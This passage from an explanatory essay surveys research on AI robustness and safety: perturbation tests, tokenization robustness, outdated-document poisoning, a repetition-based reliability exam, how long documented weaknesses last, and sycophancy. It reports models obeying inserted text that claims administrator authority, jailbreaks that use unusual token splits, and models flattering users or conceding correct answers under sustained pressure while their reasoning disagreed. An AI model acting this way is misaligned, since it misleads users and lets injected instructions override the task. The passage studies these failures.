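Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose with capability, as did scores on tests of moral knowledge and on adversarially written reading questions. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, did not reliably rise, and neither did scores on a test of social bias in ambiguous situations. More capable models had more knowledge that could help someone build weapons, so they were less safe by that measure.

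Whether calibration improves with capability depends on the metric. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, improved strongly with capability, but a measure of calibration error alone did not. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so a model can improve its score by getting more answers right without becoming better calibrated.

These correlations count against the idea that every kind of good behaviour falls as capability rises. They can't show whether developers could change one without the other, as five invented models illustrate:

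| Model | Capability | Safety score | Safety score after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 52 | 72 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 75 | 95 |
| E | 80 | 71 | 91 |

The squared rank differences add up to 4, so ρ is 0.8, a strong correlation. Extra training then raises every safety score by 20 points without changing capability, but ρ is still 0.8 because no model has changed rank. A high correlation may also arise because the richest companies train larger models and do more safety work. A low correlation is more informative about separability, since it means that existing models with similar capability differ in the safety measure. Even so, it doesn't show how much capability, if any, a particular model would lose if its safety were improved.

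### Rewording, distraction and conflicting instructions

Perturbation tests change the input, not the model. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) turned 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 variants of increasing severity. Some variants paraphrased the problem, added spelling mistakes, changed the layout or inserted irrelevant sentences. Others added instructions that conflicted with the task, or made the problem impossible to answer. A model "collapses" on one kind of change at the first severity level where its accuracy drops below 80% of its score on the original problems, so a model that originally scored 95% collapses when it drops below 76%.

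The stronger models of the four handled changes to wording, spelling and layout well. Earlier work had found much greater fragility. Golsefid cites one earlier result in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The performance of all four models collapsed when added text told them to ignore the problem or claimed to come from an administrator. They also did badly on problems with an impossible premise, usually calculating an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility, but they reliably refused problems that left out essential information.

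The models were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini, all well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of current performance, but the pattern is still useful. Handling a spelling mistake and solving the problem both require working out what the question means, so the same ability helps with both. Following instructions is also an ability, but it makes a model vulnerable to bad instructions unless training has taught it which instructions take priority.

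### Models of equal ability can differ in robustness

The same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A model normally receives "time" as one token, but it could also receive the word as "t" and "ime", or as four separate letters. Earlier research found that models cope well with such unusual splits in English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested them in 27 languages on six tasks, including mathematics, reading and general knowledge.

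| Model | Average score with normal tokens | Relative drop with random splits | Relative drop with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 10% | 21% |

Llama and Qwen have almost the same number of parameters and average score on ordinary text, but splitting the text into tokens at random lowers Llama's score about twice as much. Gemma has the highest score on ordinary text, yet it loses more than Qwen when the text is split into single characters. Capability alone therefore does not explain how robust these models are to changes in tokenization. Scores fell most in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

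Extra training on text split into tokens in various ways made the models more robust, and training on English alone also helped in other languages. This is a modest counterexample to the claim that robustness needs a different kind of model. Few users will ever cause this artificial disturbance, though attackers have used unusual splits to get around safety training.

Misleading documents are a more ordinary danger. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested twelve models on facts and recommendations that had since been reversed, in fields such as medicine, law and software. Without any document, stronger models were more accurate on recent reversals, with accuracy rising from 61% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. Resistance to an outdated document did not rise with model strength. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own, but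 a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

This is compatible with the finding by Kukreja and colleagues that larger base models are better at rejecting false claims such as "The capital of Germany is Munich". Nearly all the training text about Germany's capital contradicts that claim, whereas an outdated medical guideline looks authoritative and was once correct. Models often need to rely on documents over their own memory, because otherwise search could never correct their errors or supply facts that have changed since training. But a model that always does so will be wrong whenever the documents are out of date. Checking a document's date could reduce errors from both outdated documents and outdated memory, which would improve both ability and robustness.

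### Getting easy questions right every time

Asking the same question repeatedly tests robustness without changing the wording. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built around repetition, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions, 544 in total. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

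The researchers compared 18 models on two scores. The lenient score measures whether a model can succeed at least once in several tries, and the strict score measures whether it succeeds consistently across repeated attempts and related questions. The top five models scored 100% on the lenient score but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. According to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Astra scored 92.4%, falling short on about 10 of the 136 groups.

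A low error rate is enough to produce a gap of this size. The top five models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each of four attempts gets all four right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴ = 0.885). To get all four right 99% of the time, it would need about 99.75% on each. Small improvements in accuracy therefore matter a lot for work that has to succeed every time. This calculation is LeCun's compounding formula applied to attempts instead of tokens.

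Other models had much larger gaps between their lenient and strict scores. Among the twelve models in the main comparison, the lenient score was always at least 98.5%, but the strict score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Being able to answer a question therefore doesn't determine how dependably a model answers it. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text and symbols. Those failures seem to come more from unreliable perception than from general inconsistency.

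For the exam, the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts, and they also wanted failures that people would find surprising. This selection makes the exam good at separating models, but the results overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general.

### How long documented weaknesses last

Tests run at a single point in time can't show whether a weakness is permanent. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited claims about language models, most of them about weaknesses. They used 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 and fitted a trend to each effect. They classed a claim as expired if its effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less by the end of September 2026.

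| Result by September 2026 | Claims | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, missing facts in the middle of a long text |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing software packages, hallucinating in specialised fields, giving in to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges favouring their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

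In 2023, 55% of the citations that ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, though some other models still invented some. The claim can expire before fake citations disappear entirely. If the effect is the share of citations that are fake, the claim expires once the trend falls to 11%, a fifth of the 2023 figure.

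Губайловский's Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, gives an average lifetime of about 16 months. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the problem, while a stereotyped description of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. Queen and Zou estimated lifetimes only for claims that had expired, so the average leaves out the 28 claims that had not and is not the expected lifetime of a newly discovered weakness.

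The expired findings are hard to reconcile with the strict claim. Several of them once looked like natural consequences of how language models work. For example, letters are hard to count for a program that reads tokens, and a program that generates likely text can easily invent a citation. Newer models improved on both while becoming more capable. The study can't separate the causes of this improvement, because later release dates coincide with larger models, more reasoning training and deliberate repairs. Developers are also most likely to fix well-known weaknesses, and some may have trained on the published examples, so these 50 effects may have declined faster than unpublicised weaknesses.

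### Which kinds of sycophancy grew

The study found that models' tendency to praise something more when the user has said they like it has grown stronger, but that models now abandon correct answers much less often when a user challenges them. These findings are narrower than the Russian report's headline, which is that models flatter users more and more. Six of the study's eleven claims about sycophancy and deception expired, about the same proportion as for reasoning (five of nine).

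Training probably causes at least some flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it responded enthusiastically to almost any idea, including harmful ones. The company said it had relied too much on users' immediate ratings, as the Russian report recounts. Users often rate agreement highly, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree. This fits the training claim about value instability and suggests rewarding something other than immediate approval as a remedy.

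Information about a user can make a model more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of conversations from each of 38 people. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable answers by 45%. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the added conversations were artificial. A second kind of sycophancy, reflecting the user's point of view, increased only when a model could accurately infer that view from the conversations. Here an ability makes a fault possible, because a model can't mirror opinions it hasn't detected. The same ability lets a model explain a subject in terms the user will understand, and a model can recognise a view without adopting it.

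Single challenges have lost much of their effect on models, but long arguments remain a problem. Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who adapted its arguments for up to 25 turns, using 100 questions with false premises and 100 unethical requests. All seven models tested gave in more often as the conversation grew longer, so short tests underestimate the problem. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with giving in. In the models whose reasoning was visible, the reasoning often kept the correct position while the reply conceded the point, so those failures were not due to a lack of knowledge.
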